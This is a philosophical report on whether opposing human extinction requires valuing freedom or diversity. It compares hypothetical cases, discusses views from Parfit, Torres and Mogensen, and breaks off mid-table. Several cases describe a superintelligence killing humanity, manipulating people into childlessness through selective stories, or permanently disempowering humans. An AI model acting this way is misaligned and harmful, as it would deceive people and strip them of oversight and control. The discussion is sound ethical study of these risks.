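# Whether the case against human extinction depends on valuing freedom or diversity

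## The question, the three values and five test cases

Most people find the prospect of human extinction, the end of the species *Homo sapiens*, terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be horrific, yet billions of people will die in any case, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that, without such a catastrophe, others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives the future could hold. Others hold that humanity is valuable in itself and that people have reason to conserve it. A person might also care mainly that human beings continue to run their own lives, or that the world continues to contain many different kinds of human lives.

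An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would end all of this at once, so the choice among reasons for opposing extinction matters little in that case. It could matter more with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two people oppose human extinction, one because she wants the species to continue and the other because he wants people to govern themselves. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but looked after everyone kindly, she might have no complaint, while he would have lost what he cared about. If humanity instead died out peacefully and left behind conscious machines with free lives of their own, she would object. He might or might not, depending on whether he wanted *human* self-government in particular. Torres (2025) warns in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that people who all say humanity should avoid extinction may agree only superficially.

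Does the case against human extinction succeed without appeal to freedom or diversity? If so, how many of the other disasters AI might cause does it also apply to?

### What counts as extinction

Torres offers a minimal definition: human extinction has occurred if there were instances of the type "humanity" at one time and none at some later time. Whether an event counts as extinction then depends on what counts as an instance. In the narrow sense, only members of *Homo sapiens* count, and extinction happens when the last of them dies. Many writers use a broader sense. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom humanity is "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who include any descendants, including non-biological ones, whose moral status (roughly, how much they matter in their own right) is at least comparable to ours.

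The broad definitions also conflict with one another. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, killed every human being and carried on alone, humanity would still exist on Bostrom's wording, as Torres points out, because the AI would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's wording, whether humanity still existed would depend on whether the AI had moral status like ours and counted as a descendant.

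Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a reason to prefer a broad definition. She first considers defining the catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds two problems. Humanity cannot outlast the eventual heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction can be a catastrophe that bears on anyone's decisions. And if humans were replaced by other beings with the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans special, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She therefore settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, considers machine successors of this kind and concludes that humanity would be over, however accomplished they were.

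Mogensen thinks that the right meaning of "human" depends on a person's ethical commitments. This seems correct, and it is a reason not to use a definition to settle an ethical question. Anyone who adopts a broad sense has already decided that a good enough successor makes up for the loss of the species. To leave that open to argument, this report uses "human extinction" to mean the premature end of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything valuable succeeds it. The choice makes no difference for most threats in the near future, since, as Mogensen notes, the hard cases become less likely the nearer the date. An AI successor would be an exception if one could arrive soon.

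Torres also distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *Being Extinct*, the state of there being no more humans. The difference is roughly like that between dying and being dead. Someone may dread the pain of dying but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both. Almost everyone agrees that a process full of suffering and early death would be bad. Further-loss views hold that something else about extinction is also bad, which equivalence views deny. The distinction has some practical importance for AI, because a machine could cause the same final state by violence or by persuasion.

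### Valuing survival, diversity and freedom

Valuing survival means wanting human beings to go on existing. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, distinguishes the view that the whole value of humanity's future comes from the welfare of the people who would live in it from the view that humanity's existence has some further value. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, similarly contrasts wanting humanity to last because there is reason to maximise the number of happy lives with wanting it to last because sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. In this report, "survival arguments" include arguments of both kinds, as well as the objection that a catastrophe would kill people who are now alive.

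Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, while instrumental value is the value it has as a means to something else. A person may want to keep a dying language because it is good in itself, or because its speakers know how to farm through a drought. Only the first reason treats the language as having final value.

People who value diversity think it is better to have many kinds of life, culture or mind, with real differences between them and no one kind crowding out the rest. People who value freedom think it is important that people can direct their own lives, individually and collectively. Philosophers disagree about whether having a master who never interferes takes this away.

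Someone who values only survival for its own sake can still protect diversity and freedom as means to it. Many separate communities may survive a disaster that would destroy a single one, and free citizens may catch a mistake that their rulers missed. But that person has no reason to defend diversity or freedom once it stops being useful for survival.

We call an argument *separate* if it still supports its conclusion for someone who gives the other values no weight. To test an argument, we list its premises, remove any that rely on the other values, and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, someone might argue that extinction would be bad because it would end the use of every human language, and a variety of languages is good for its own sake. A person indifferent to diversity will reject the second premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the first alone, so this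 argument is not separate from diversity.

An argument can mention freedom and still pass the test. Suppose someone reasons that free people tend to be happy, so a long future of free people would contain much happiness, which extinction would forfeit. Freedom appears in this argument only as a cause of happiness, so someone who doesn't value freedom for its own sake can accept every step, provided that the claim about what makes people happy is true. The test depends on the role each premise plays, which a search for the word "freedom" will not reveal. An argument that passes may still have a false premise, or it may be sound but apply to fewer outcomes than its supporters hope.

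### How freedom and diversity depend on survival

Human extinction would end every free human life and every human culture, so anyone who wants human freedom or diversity to continue has a reason to oppose it. But people can go on existing after losing their freedom, their diversity, or both.

In a passage that Torres quotes, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler writes that singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes all consist in human activity or depend on it, and will disappear with the human race. Scheffler also sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing such things and wanting them to last. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* goes further, claiming that the mere prospect of humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten people's ability to treat other things as mattering to them at all.

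Valuing freedom does not necessarily imply opposing extinction. Someone may think that people must be free for as long as they exist, without wanting humanity to exist forever. Extinction would leave no people to be free, but it would not violate that principle. Someone else may value freedom in any being, and be content with free machines. The same is true of diversity. These values therefore give a reason against extinction only to those who want *human* freedom or *human* diversity to *continue*, as many people do.

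The dependence also leaves open whether opponents of extinction need these values. People who love freedom have a reason to want humanity to survive, but others might want the same thing without appealing to freedom. To find out, we have to apply the test for separateness to each argument for survival.

Even a survival argument that passes may condemn extinction but not apply to a world in which humans live on without power. Whether survival arguments are enough to condemn extinction is therefore a narrower question than whether they are enough to condemn every AI-driven catastrophe. Here, "AI-driven catastrophe" means any outcome in which AI kills humanity, replaces it, permanently deprives it of power or permanently makes it uniform. Using the term does not imply that every such outcome is bad.

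Greaves explains that specialists in these risks worry at least as much about outcomes that seem similarly bad but leave people alive. One of her examples is an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Most future people in this example have very low welfare, and their misery is enough to explain why the outcome is bad, without appealing to the loss of freedom. She adds that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle make an outcome similarly bad. A regime that kept its subjects comfortable would test that possibility.

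### Five test cases

Five imagined outcomes help to separate the three values. They are more clear-cut than anything likely to happen. A realistic disaster would damage several values at once, which would make it unclear which loss a person was objecting to.

In the killing case, AI systems kill everyone and nothing of moral value remains. Torres doubts that AI will do this, but sketches a version in which a superintelligence improves itself, learns to manipulate the physical world in ways no human can understand, and kills everyone within a week. In a more ordinary version, the superintelligence attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while undermining food supplies, finance and government.

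Humanity could also end without anyone dying early. Fanciullo's definition of extinction expressly allows for a final generation that lives out its years and has no successors. In the childlessness case, everyone freely decides not to have children, humanity dies out and nothing succeeds it. This doesn't require AI, but Torres imagines a version in which a superintelligence convinces people everywhere that birth is always a net harm, as the philosopher David Benatar argues, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres first describes the superintelligence's talent as "social manipulation", and manipulated choices may not be free. The childlessness case therefore requires Torres's later variant, in which good arguments persuade people and nobody coerces them.

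The replacement case is just as peaceful, but conscious AIs with free and varied lives succeed humanity. Finneron-Burns suggests that such successors could be minds transferred from human brains to computers, or artificial intelligences that had become conscious. As she describes them, they would have a culture, make scientific discoveries and experience emotions, and they might live longer than people do and never feel physical pain. On the broad definition Greaves gives, no extinction has taken place.

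In the custody case, humans live on in comfort and in many cultures, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can displace them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this kind of outcome permanent human disempowerment and note that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout it. They describe how it could happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another, each time for sensible reasons, until the institutions through which they could challenge or revise the arrangement have withered. They apply the term only if people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining control, so extensive delegation alone or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

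In the uniformity case, humans live on and govern themselves, but they have freely and permanently converged on one culture and one outlook. AI could bring this about if, for example, people everywhere took advice from the same few systems for generations and came to agree about everything important. Nobody would stop them from changing their minds, but they never do.

| Case | Does humanity survive? | Freedom, and for whom | Diversity, and for whom |
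|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | No | None, for anyone | None, for anyone |
| Childlessness | No | For the last generation of humans; afterwards none | For the last generation of humans; afterwards none |
| Replacement | No | For humans until they die out; then for AI successors only | For humans until they die out; then for AI successors only |
| Custody | Yes | Humans keep minor choices at most | For humans, in their many cultures |
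| Uniformity | Yes | For humans, singly and together | None of culture or outlook |

The killing and childlessness cases both end with no humans and no successors, so anyone who judges them differently must be responding to the process of Going Extinct. The process is equally gentle in the childlessness and replacement cases, but only replacement leaves successors. In the custody and uniformity cases, people survive but lose one value, freedom or diversity, and keep the other. If they lost both, the case would be easier to condemn, but it would be harder to tell which loss the objection rested on.

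## The deaths of people now alive

The simplest argument against extinction by AI appeals to the people it would kill.

1. Killing people against their will is gravely wrong, unless there is some special justification such as self-defence.
2. An AI that exterminated humanity would kill more than eight billion people against their will, with no such justification.
3. People have strong reason to prevent killing on that scale if they can.
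4. So people have strong reason to oppose any AI that would exterminate humanity.

Perhaps an AI cannot act wrongly, any more than an avalanche can. In that case, whoever knowingly built or released it would be the one acting wrongly, and the argument would still work if its first premise became a claim about how bad such deaths are.

Neither future generations nor diversity appears in the premises. Killing all eight billion people would be no less wrong if they spoke one language and shared one outlook. It is harder to say whether the argument relies on freedom, because the words "against their will" seem to appeal to people's right to decide for themselves.

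### What the deaths explain

Almost everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or involuntary premature death. Torres calls this the consensus view. Even most people who want humanity to die out share it. Benatar, for example, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", and accepts only the latter, through people choosing not to have children. The few exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group that advocates exterminating humanity to protect the biosphere.

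Equivalence theorists, who include Torres "with some qualifications", think the consensus view fully explains why extinction would be bad. To them, extinction is just a catastrophe with the highest possible death toll. If a disaster kills everyone over the course of a week, each death makes it worse, but the end of humanity adds no further harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, thought the difference between 99% of humanity dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone would destroy all future value.

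An equivalence theorist can still take extinction seriously. Torres points out that people respond badly to large numbers, so the difference between three and four murders feels greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, though each is a difference of one person. Torres suggests writing out a million deaths as "100,000 deaths, plus 100,000 deaths", and so on, until "100,000 deaths" appears ten times. For eight billion deaths, it would have to appear 80,000 times.

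Extinction could also bring a kind of suffering that other disasters usually don't. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world, which wouldn't help if everyone knew that it was. Torres calls the claim that dying out may involve this extra despair the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis", and traces it to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic. Benatar believes procreation is generally wrong, but he thinks the last generation's lives might be miserable enough to justify creating some new people so that humanity could die out in phases.

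This despair may help to reconcile two of Torres's claims. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) describes catastrophes that cause extinction as different in kind from those that don't, yet as an equivalence theorist Torres sees only a difference of degree. Both claims could be true if living through extinction is a different kind of experience, but the badness of extinction still consists of suffering and early death.

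The extra despair is bad whatever people despair about. A man might be distraught because human freedom is about to end, or because nobody will carry on the traditions he loves. Someone who cares about neither can still see that he is suffering, so counting the despair as bad requires no premise about freedom or diversity. Equivalence theorists can also raise it as an objection in the childlessness case, since a last generation could freely choose to have no children and still find its old age bleak, though the objection would not apply if those people were content.

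### Who could object to extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position with a different argument, based on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Only individuals' reasons for objecting count. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this excludes appeals to impersonal value, such as the thought that the universe is better for having happy people in it.

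Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

Finneron-Burns argues against counting the unborn because nobody bears the burden of not being created. If people follow a principle that lets them not create someone, that person never exists, so they have not failed to consider anyone's interests. The reply that the missing lives would still have made the world better appeals to impersonal value. She rejects the loss of civilisation as an objection to extinction on the same ground. In her doctoral thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (2015), she also mentions the idea that human extinction would be a loss to biodiversity, and asks who would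 be there to lament it. A contractualist of this kind cannot appeal to the final value of diversity even if she believes in it.

The two remaining reasons apply to many cases. In the thesis, Finneron-Burns imagines a principle requiring the surgical sterilisation of every man and woman, which anyone could reject because of the pain. A drug that painlessly prevented all reproduction would still leave many people in despair about having no descendants, or about working on projects that nobody would live to benefit from, such as a search for a cure for cancer. Not everyone would have to feel this way, because one group's complaint, if serious enough, can be grounds for rejecting a principle. Finneron-Burns uses "current people" to mean whoever is alive when extinction comes, so the argument would also protect people a century from now.

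If an AI painlessly killed everyone in their sleep, the victims would still lose their lives early, and the thesis stipulates that premature death is a harm. If everyone willingly stopped having children, and nobody suffered or died early, nobody would have a complaint. Finneron-Burns would therefore condemn the killing but permit extinction through childlessness.

Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualists don't have to ignore the unborn. They think Finneron-Burns considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They draw on a late paper by Parfit, who argued that existing can be good for a person without being *better* for her than never existing. One outcome can then be worse than another because it benefits people less, even if it is worse for nobody. If humanity died out, people who could have had good lives would miss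 this benefit, and Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why that couldn't be grounds for rejecting a principle that allowed extinction.

Beard and Kaczmarek also point to lives that are worse than nothing. It seems wrong to create a child who will have such a life, so a benefit or burden can count morally even if it comes with existence. A contractualist could answer that the miserable child will exist and be owed a justification, whereas the happy child whom nobody creates will not. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the reason to create the happy child comes from the outcome in which that child exists and is glad to. This reply seems irrelevant if contractualism is about being able to justify oneself to actual people. It is more promising if contractualism also requires considering what would be good for anyone one might create.

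Finneron-Burns also worries that if possible people could complain, almost every act would be wrong, because it would leave countless possible people uncreated. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to be created may weigh less than those of existing people, but they concede that none of this would force a contractualist to change her mind. If they are right, extinction could be wrong even in the childlessness case, with no appeal to freedom or diversity, but the objection would then be about the value of future lives.

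### Is freedom a hidden premise?

One explanation of why killing is wrong is that it takes away the rest of a life worth living. Another is that it violates the victim's autonomy, her authority over her own life. Both apply to most murders. But if a man has a week of misery left and wants to live it, killing him takes away little that is good, while completely overriding his choice.

If killing is wrong because of the life it takes, the first premise can drop the words "against their will" and become the claim that it is gravely wrong to kill people who have good years ahead of them. This version leaves out a few victims and may imply that a child's death is worse than a very old person's, but the conclusion still follows when the victims include nearly everyone. The argument against the killing case then relies on neither freedom nor diversity. But if killing is wrong only because it violates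 autonomy, someone who gives freedom no weight has no reason to accept the first premise, so the argument depends on valuing freedom.

This matters more when AI offers people a chance of longer life along with a risk of death. Everyone now alive will die anyway, which can be used to argue for taking that risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models include only people who already exist, and suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

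A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. If there is a probability *p* that it goes badly and everyone dies at once, the expected number of years is (1 − *p*) × 400, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 90%. Bostrom's models also allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less to people who already have many. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that any overall verdict would require considering other important factors.

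Even so, someone who opposes extinction only because of the years it would take from people now alive could end up accepting a frighteningly high risk that an AI kills everyone, if the AI might instead save them. Autonomy gives her a reason to refuse, because patients normally consent to risky surgery and nobody has asked eight billion people whether they accept this risk. The argument from killing doesn't need to appeal to freedom when an AI would certainly kill everyone, but it is weaker without that appeal when the AI might save them.

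### Instant, painless death

Torres also imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning, so nobody has time to despair. A follower of the ancient philosopher Epicurus would say that this harms nobody, because while a person is alive her death hasn't happened, and afterwards she isn't there for it to harm. Painlessly killing half of humanity would still hurt the survivors who loved the dead. An Epicurean who counted only harms would therefore have to think it worse than killing everyone at once, which would leave no mourners.

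That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to look again at the Epicurean view. The usual reply is that a loss can be bad for someone even if she never feels it. A woman who dies in her sleep at thirty has had a worse life than if she had lived happily to eighty. As Torres notes, an equivalence theorist who accepts this can call instant extinction very bad. Those who value autonomy can also reply that the AI had no right to decide whether she lived, whether or not dying harmed her. An Epicurean who gives freedom no weight can use neither reply, so for that person the argument from killing fails in this version of the case.

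Equivalence theorists who reject Epicurus, however, need to explain how death differs from Being Extinct. One reason Torres gives for seeing nothing bad in Being Extinct is that nobody would be around to suffer humanity's nonexistence, but nobody is around to suffer their own death either. The best answer is probably that someone who dies existed and had a future to lose, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek would say that missing out on a benefit can still matter.

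### Persuading everyone not to have children

Torres expects that equivalence theorists would not object if a superintelligence persuaded everyone not to have children, provided that it used genuinely good arguments and coerced nobody.

Suppose instead that it learned what each person was most afraid of, invented thousands of stories from miserable parents and made sure that nobody heard from happy ones. People come to the same conclusion and die out just as slowly and contentedly. This seems much worse, but nobody has suffered or died early. Torres defines the equivalence view as the claim that extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or premature death. On that definition, the manipulation makes no difference. Torres also says, more broadly, that the badness of extinction depends entirely on the details of Going Extinct, which could include manipulation. But the manipulation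 seems wrong here because it stops people from deciding for themselves, and that won't persuade someone who gives freedom no weight.

She might point out that many of these people would have loved being parents. This is a real loss to living people, and Finneron-Burns could count it if it caused them distress. But they would have lost the same thing if good arguments had persuaded them, so the loss can't explain why manipulation is worse. It would also disappear if the AI helped them find as much happiness in something else.

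In practice it may be hard to tell which version has occurred. An AI could use only sound arguments and still withhold the best counterarguments. It would help to know whether the AI could have persuaded people just as easily that everyone *should* have children. If so, their agreement may be evidence of little more than its skill at persuasion.

In the childlessness case, people are free by stipulation. If they are also content, they have no complaint, and nobody will exist after them to have one. Anyone who still thinks their decision not to have children is a tragedy has to explain what is lost when nobody is harmed.

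## The lives and achievements that would be lost

One argument against extinction is that the world would lose the happiness of everyone who would otherwise have lived. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. He didn't think this made it wrong for any one person to stay celibate, and he used celibacy as an example of behaviour that common sense permits only because few people are likely to copy it. But he would have condemned the result of everyone choosing childlessness, even if nobody suffered or died early.

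Parfit relied on a similar thought when he argued that a nuclear war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, since survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree and to think that the difference between peace and 99% dying is greater than the difference between 99% and everyone dying. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

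### Adding up future lives

The total view makes this thought precise. It ranks outcomes by the combined welfare of everyone who ever lives. If *w*₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, *w*₂ the second's, and so on for all *N* people, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

A life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing counts as zero, and a life worse than nothing counts as a negative number. As Mogensen notes, a good life adds the same amount to the sum however many people already exist.

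The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that extinction might prevent 500 trillion lives. He assumed a steady population of 5 billion, lives of 100 years and a future of 10 million years, with 50 million people born each year.

We can put this number into Parfit's comparison, using today's population of about eight billion. A war that killed 99% would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the remaining 80 million would also prevent 500 trillion lives, a loss more than 60,000 times as large. Even if a slow recovery from the war prevented 100 billion births, the loss from killing the last 1% would still be over 4,000 times as large.

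The argument against extinction then goes as follows.

1. One outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare.
2. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people will probably live, and their lives will on average be worth living.
3. If humanity dies out, nothing else will supply as much welfare in their place.
4. So human extinction would probably be far worse than survival, even if nobody suffered or died early.

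These premises don't include freedom or diversity, and *V* has no term for either. On the total view, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of people with the same levels of welfare, even if people speak a thousand languages in one world and only one in the other. Freedom and diversity count only to the extent that they change how well people's lives go.

Freedom and diversity might greatly affect how well people's lives go. Some theories of welfare even treat freedom as part of a good life, so that a contented prisoner is worse off than he feels. But someone who gives freedom no weight can measure welfare by pleasure alone and still accept all four steps of the argument. The argument therefore doesn't depend on valuing freedom or diversity. Fanciullo is among the philosophers who argue that welfare alone can explain why humanity's future is valuable.

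*V* also has no term for the species, so the third premise is less secure than it looks. Sidgwick called universal childlessness a crime on the assumption that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Mogensen points out that humans have displaced many wild animals, and that populations of land vertebrate species fell by an average of 28% over forty years. If those animals have lives worth living, and enough of them would exist without us, their combined welfare could exceed ours. But many people think that wild animals mostly suffer, in which case their absence would be no loss. Conscious AIs could also make up for the lost human welfare. Torres reports an estimate that the galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, who would live in computer simulations and would not be *Homo sapiens*.

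The second premise is uncertain for a different reason. About 84% of people in one international survey that Mogensen cites called themselves very or quite happy, but sceptics suspect that people exaggerate, and the survey doesn't cover people who will live in the distant future. Late in his life, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. On the total view, extinction would be an improvement if the average future life were worse than nothing, and a larger future population would strengthen the case for extinction.

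### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson rejects the first premise. He holds that morality requires us to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. Finneron-Burns's point that nobody bears the burden of not being created supports this view. Torres explains that Narveson therefore sees nothing bad in everyone choosing to remain childless, and no obligation to keep humanity going.

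Many people find this convincing about a couple who decide not to have a child. Most of them also think it would be bad to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the *procreation asymmetry*. On this view, creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Some critics object that extinction would then be better than any future with even a few miserable people, because the happy lives in that future would count for nothing.

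Mogensen thinks this criticism fails, but his explanation also raises a problem for Narveson. Suppose Afryea exists with a welfare of 5, and we could add Beom-seok with a welfare of either 5 or 6. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two outcomes must be equally good. But they can't be, because the same two people exist in both and Beom-seok is better off in one of them. Defenders of the asymmetry must instead say that the world with Beom-seok is neither better nor worse than the world without him, nor exactly as good.

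The philosopher John Broome showed that this kind of neutrality behaves strangely. The following outcomes illustrate it.

| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Does not exist |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

The unequal outcome isn't worse than Afryea living alone, because it only adds a life worth living. The equal outcome is better than the unequal one, since the same people exist with more total welfare, shared equally. So the equal outcome can't be worse than Afryea living alone. Yet Afryea has one unit less welfare in it than she would have alone, and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a loss like hers.

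This lets believers in the asymmetry answer the charge that they must welcome extinction. Just as adding Beom-seok cancels out Afryea's loss, the many happy lives in a future could cancel out the badness of the few miserable ones. But adding people can cancel out good things in the same way. Suppose that adding Beom-seok at 1 raises Afryea from 5 to 6. An outcome with both of them at 5 would be better than this one, yet by neutrality even that outcome is no better than Afryea living alone at 5. So Afryea's gain doesn't make the world better overall if it comes with a new person.

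This is a problem for anyone who accepts Narveson's objection and hopes to oppose extinction on other grounds. Mogensen explains that the neutrality of new lives might also cancel out whatever else is good about humanity's continuing. Human freedom and the variety of human cultures can survive only if new people are born, so giving up the total view in favour of these values doesn't avoid the problem. Broome takes such results as a reason to reject neutrality altogether. Others accept that a bad change and a neutral change need not add up to a bad one, which is strange, but no stranger to many people than the view that childless couples make the world worse.

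### Science, art and moral progress

Parfit's second reason for thinking that extinction would be so bad is that it would prevent any further achievements in the "ideal goods" of science, art and moral progress. He thought that the highest of these achievements "would come in future centuries" (quoted by Mogensen). This reason doesn't require anyone to add up happiness.

*Perfectionism* is the view that excellence in such pursuits is valuable for its own sake, whether or not it makes anyone happier. In the *Iliad*, Achilles must choose between a long, contented life at home and a short, glorious one at Troy. Mogensen suggests that glory and contentment are fundamentally different goods, since glory would be a poor means to contentment.

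Freedom contributes to these achievements only as a means to discovery. Scientists need to be able to question accepted theories, and a government that punishes them for it will probably learn less. But freedom is not always necessary, since Galileo completed *Two New Sciences* under house arrest. Someone who values only knowledge could accept this part of Parfit's argument without valuing scientists' freedom for its own sake.

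Freedom is harder to separate from moral progress. If moral progress just means that people treat each other more kindly, a population of obedient servants could make some. But many people would deny that a society has made moral progress if it has become kinder while its members have lost any say in how they live. For them, freedom is part of moral progress, so this part of the argument depends on valuing freedom. They would have to drop moral progress from the list of ideal goods, leaving science and art, to get an argument that someone indifferent to freedom could accept.

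Achievement seems to require some variety. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and that each repetition is worth less until repetitions are worth nothing. If he is right, a civilisation that only repeated its ancestors' successes would add nothing, however long it lasted. But his view requires variety among achievements, which is different from variety among cultures. People who shared one culture and one outlook could still prove new theorems. They might write less original music without other traditions to borrow from, but this makes those traditions valuable as a means. Someone who would rather have ten musical traditions than one, even if the one produced as many masterpieces, values diversity for its own sake, and Parfit's argument doesn't require that preference.

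The ideal goods can therefore support an argument against extinction that doesn't depend on diversity or, if moral progress is left out, on freedom. But this argument is less reliable than it first seems. Mogensen reads Parfit as ranking worlds by their highest achievements alone. On that view, extinction after humanity's peak would involve no loss of this kind. Hurka thinks averaging achievements is more plausible than adding them up, and with averaging, a long mediocre period could make history worse. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career as a director might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. A perfectionist who expected only comfort and mindless distraction from now on might prefer humanity to end now.

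### A vast, unfree future

A supporter of the total view wouldn't want humanity to stop early for that reason, because on this view more lives are better as long as they are worth living. This leads to what we can call the *dystopia problem*: a vast population without freedom can have more total wellbeing than a small, flourishing one.

Suppose welfare runs up to 100. The table compares three possible futures with extinction, ignoring everyone who has already lived. The last column uses *critical-level utilitarianism*, an alternative Mogensen discusses, on which a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Here the level is 10, so we subtract 10 from each person's welfare before adding up the total.

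| Future | People | Welfare of each | Total | Total above a critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, free and flourishing | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 700 billion |
| Vast, unfree and drab | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | −9 trillion |
| Vast, unfree and comfortable | 1 trillion | 50 | 50 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Extinction | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, the drab future is better than the flourishing one. This is an instance of what Parfit (1984) called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are all very good. Parfit didn't want to accept it, but in *Reasons and Persons* he showed how hard it is to avoid.

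He starts with a population, A, in which everyone lives very well. He then imagines A+, which adds an equally large group elsewhere whose lives are worth living but less good. The two groups can't communicate, and nobody in the first group is worse off because the second exists. The extra people don't seem to make the world worse. A third population, B, has as many people as A+, but they are all equally well off. The worse-off group has gained more than the better-off group has lost, so B seems better than A+. But if A+ isn't worse than A, then B isn't worse than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. If we also think that adding good lives makes the world better, we can repeat the steps until we reach a huge population with lives barely worth living.

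But this argument doesn't show that an *unfree* population would be better. Parfit applies it only to extra people whose existence "does not involve social injustice". If the extra people in A+ were slaves or the subjects of a dictator, we could object to the first step. We would need a further claim to get from a vast free population to a vast unfree one, namely that taking away people's freedom is no loss if their welfare stays the same. The total view implies this claim, but someone could accept all of Parfit's steps and still reject the claim.

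Setting a critical level makes the drab future worse than extinction, but the comfortable future still scores far above the small and free one. People with a welfare of 50 are well above the critical level whether or not they can run their own lives. Averaging welfare would rank the small future highest, but Parfit showed that this has a worse problem. If most people lived in torment, having children who would be tormented slightly less would raise the average, and so count as an improvement.

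Another proposal gives some goods absolute priority over others. We could record each person's welfare as two numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures, and compare totals of lower pleasures only when the totals of higher goods are equal. No number of people with only lower pleasures could then outweigh one person with higher goods. Mogensen's examples of goods that may ennoble human lives include autonomy, artistic creativity and scientific understanding. If autonomy is among the higher goods and matters more than the others, this approach could favour the small, free future even over a vast and comfortable one, but only by treating freedom as valuable for its own sake. If autonomy is not among the higher goods, the approach would instead favour a future with a trillion unfree people who paint and study physics.

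The total view can therefore condemn extinction without appealing to freedom, but anyone who uses it that way must be ready to prefer some futures that most people would dread. Our dislike of a future with a trillion comfortable people may come partly from finding it hard to care enough about such large numbers. But that probably isn't the only reason, because many of us would dislike such a life for even one person.

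### When people find extinction uniquely bad

Surveys can partly answer whether people want humanity to survive whatever its future is like. In their first study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said that it would. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was. Their average answer to whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

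The researchers then tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 people in Britain. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order. The researchers asked only this group whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. They counted people who chose the second answer as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

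Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war or crime and much less suffering. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

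| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
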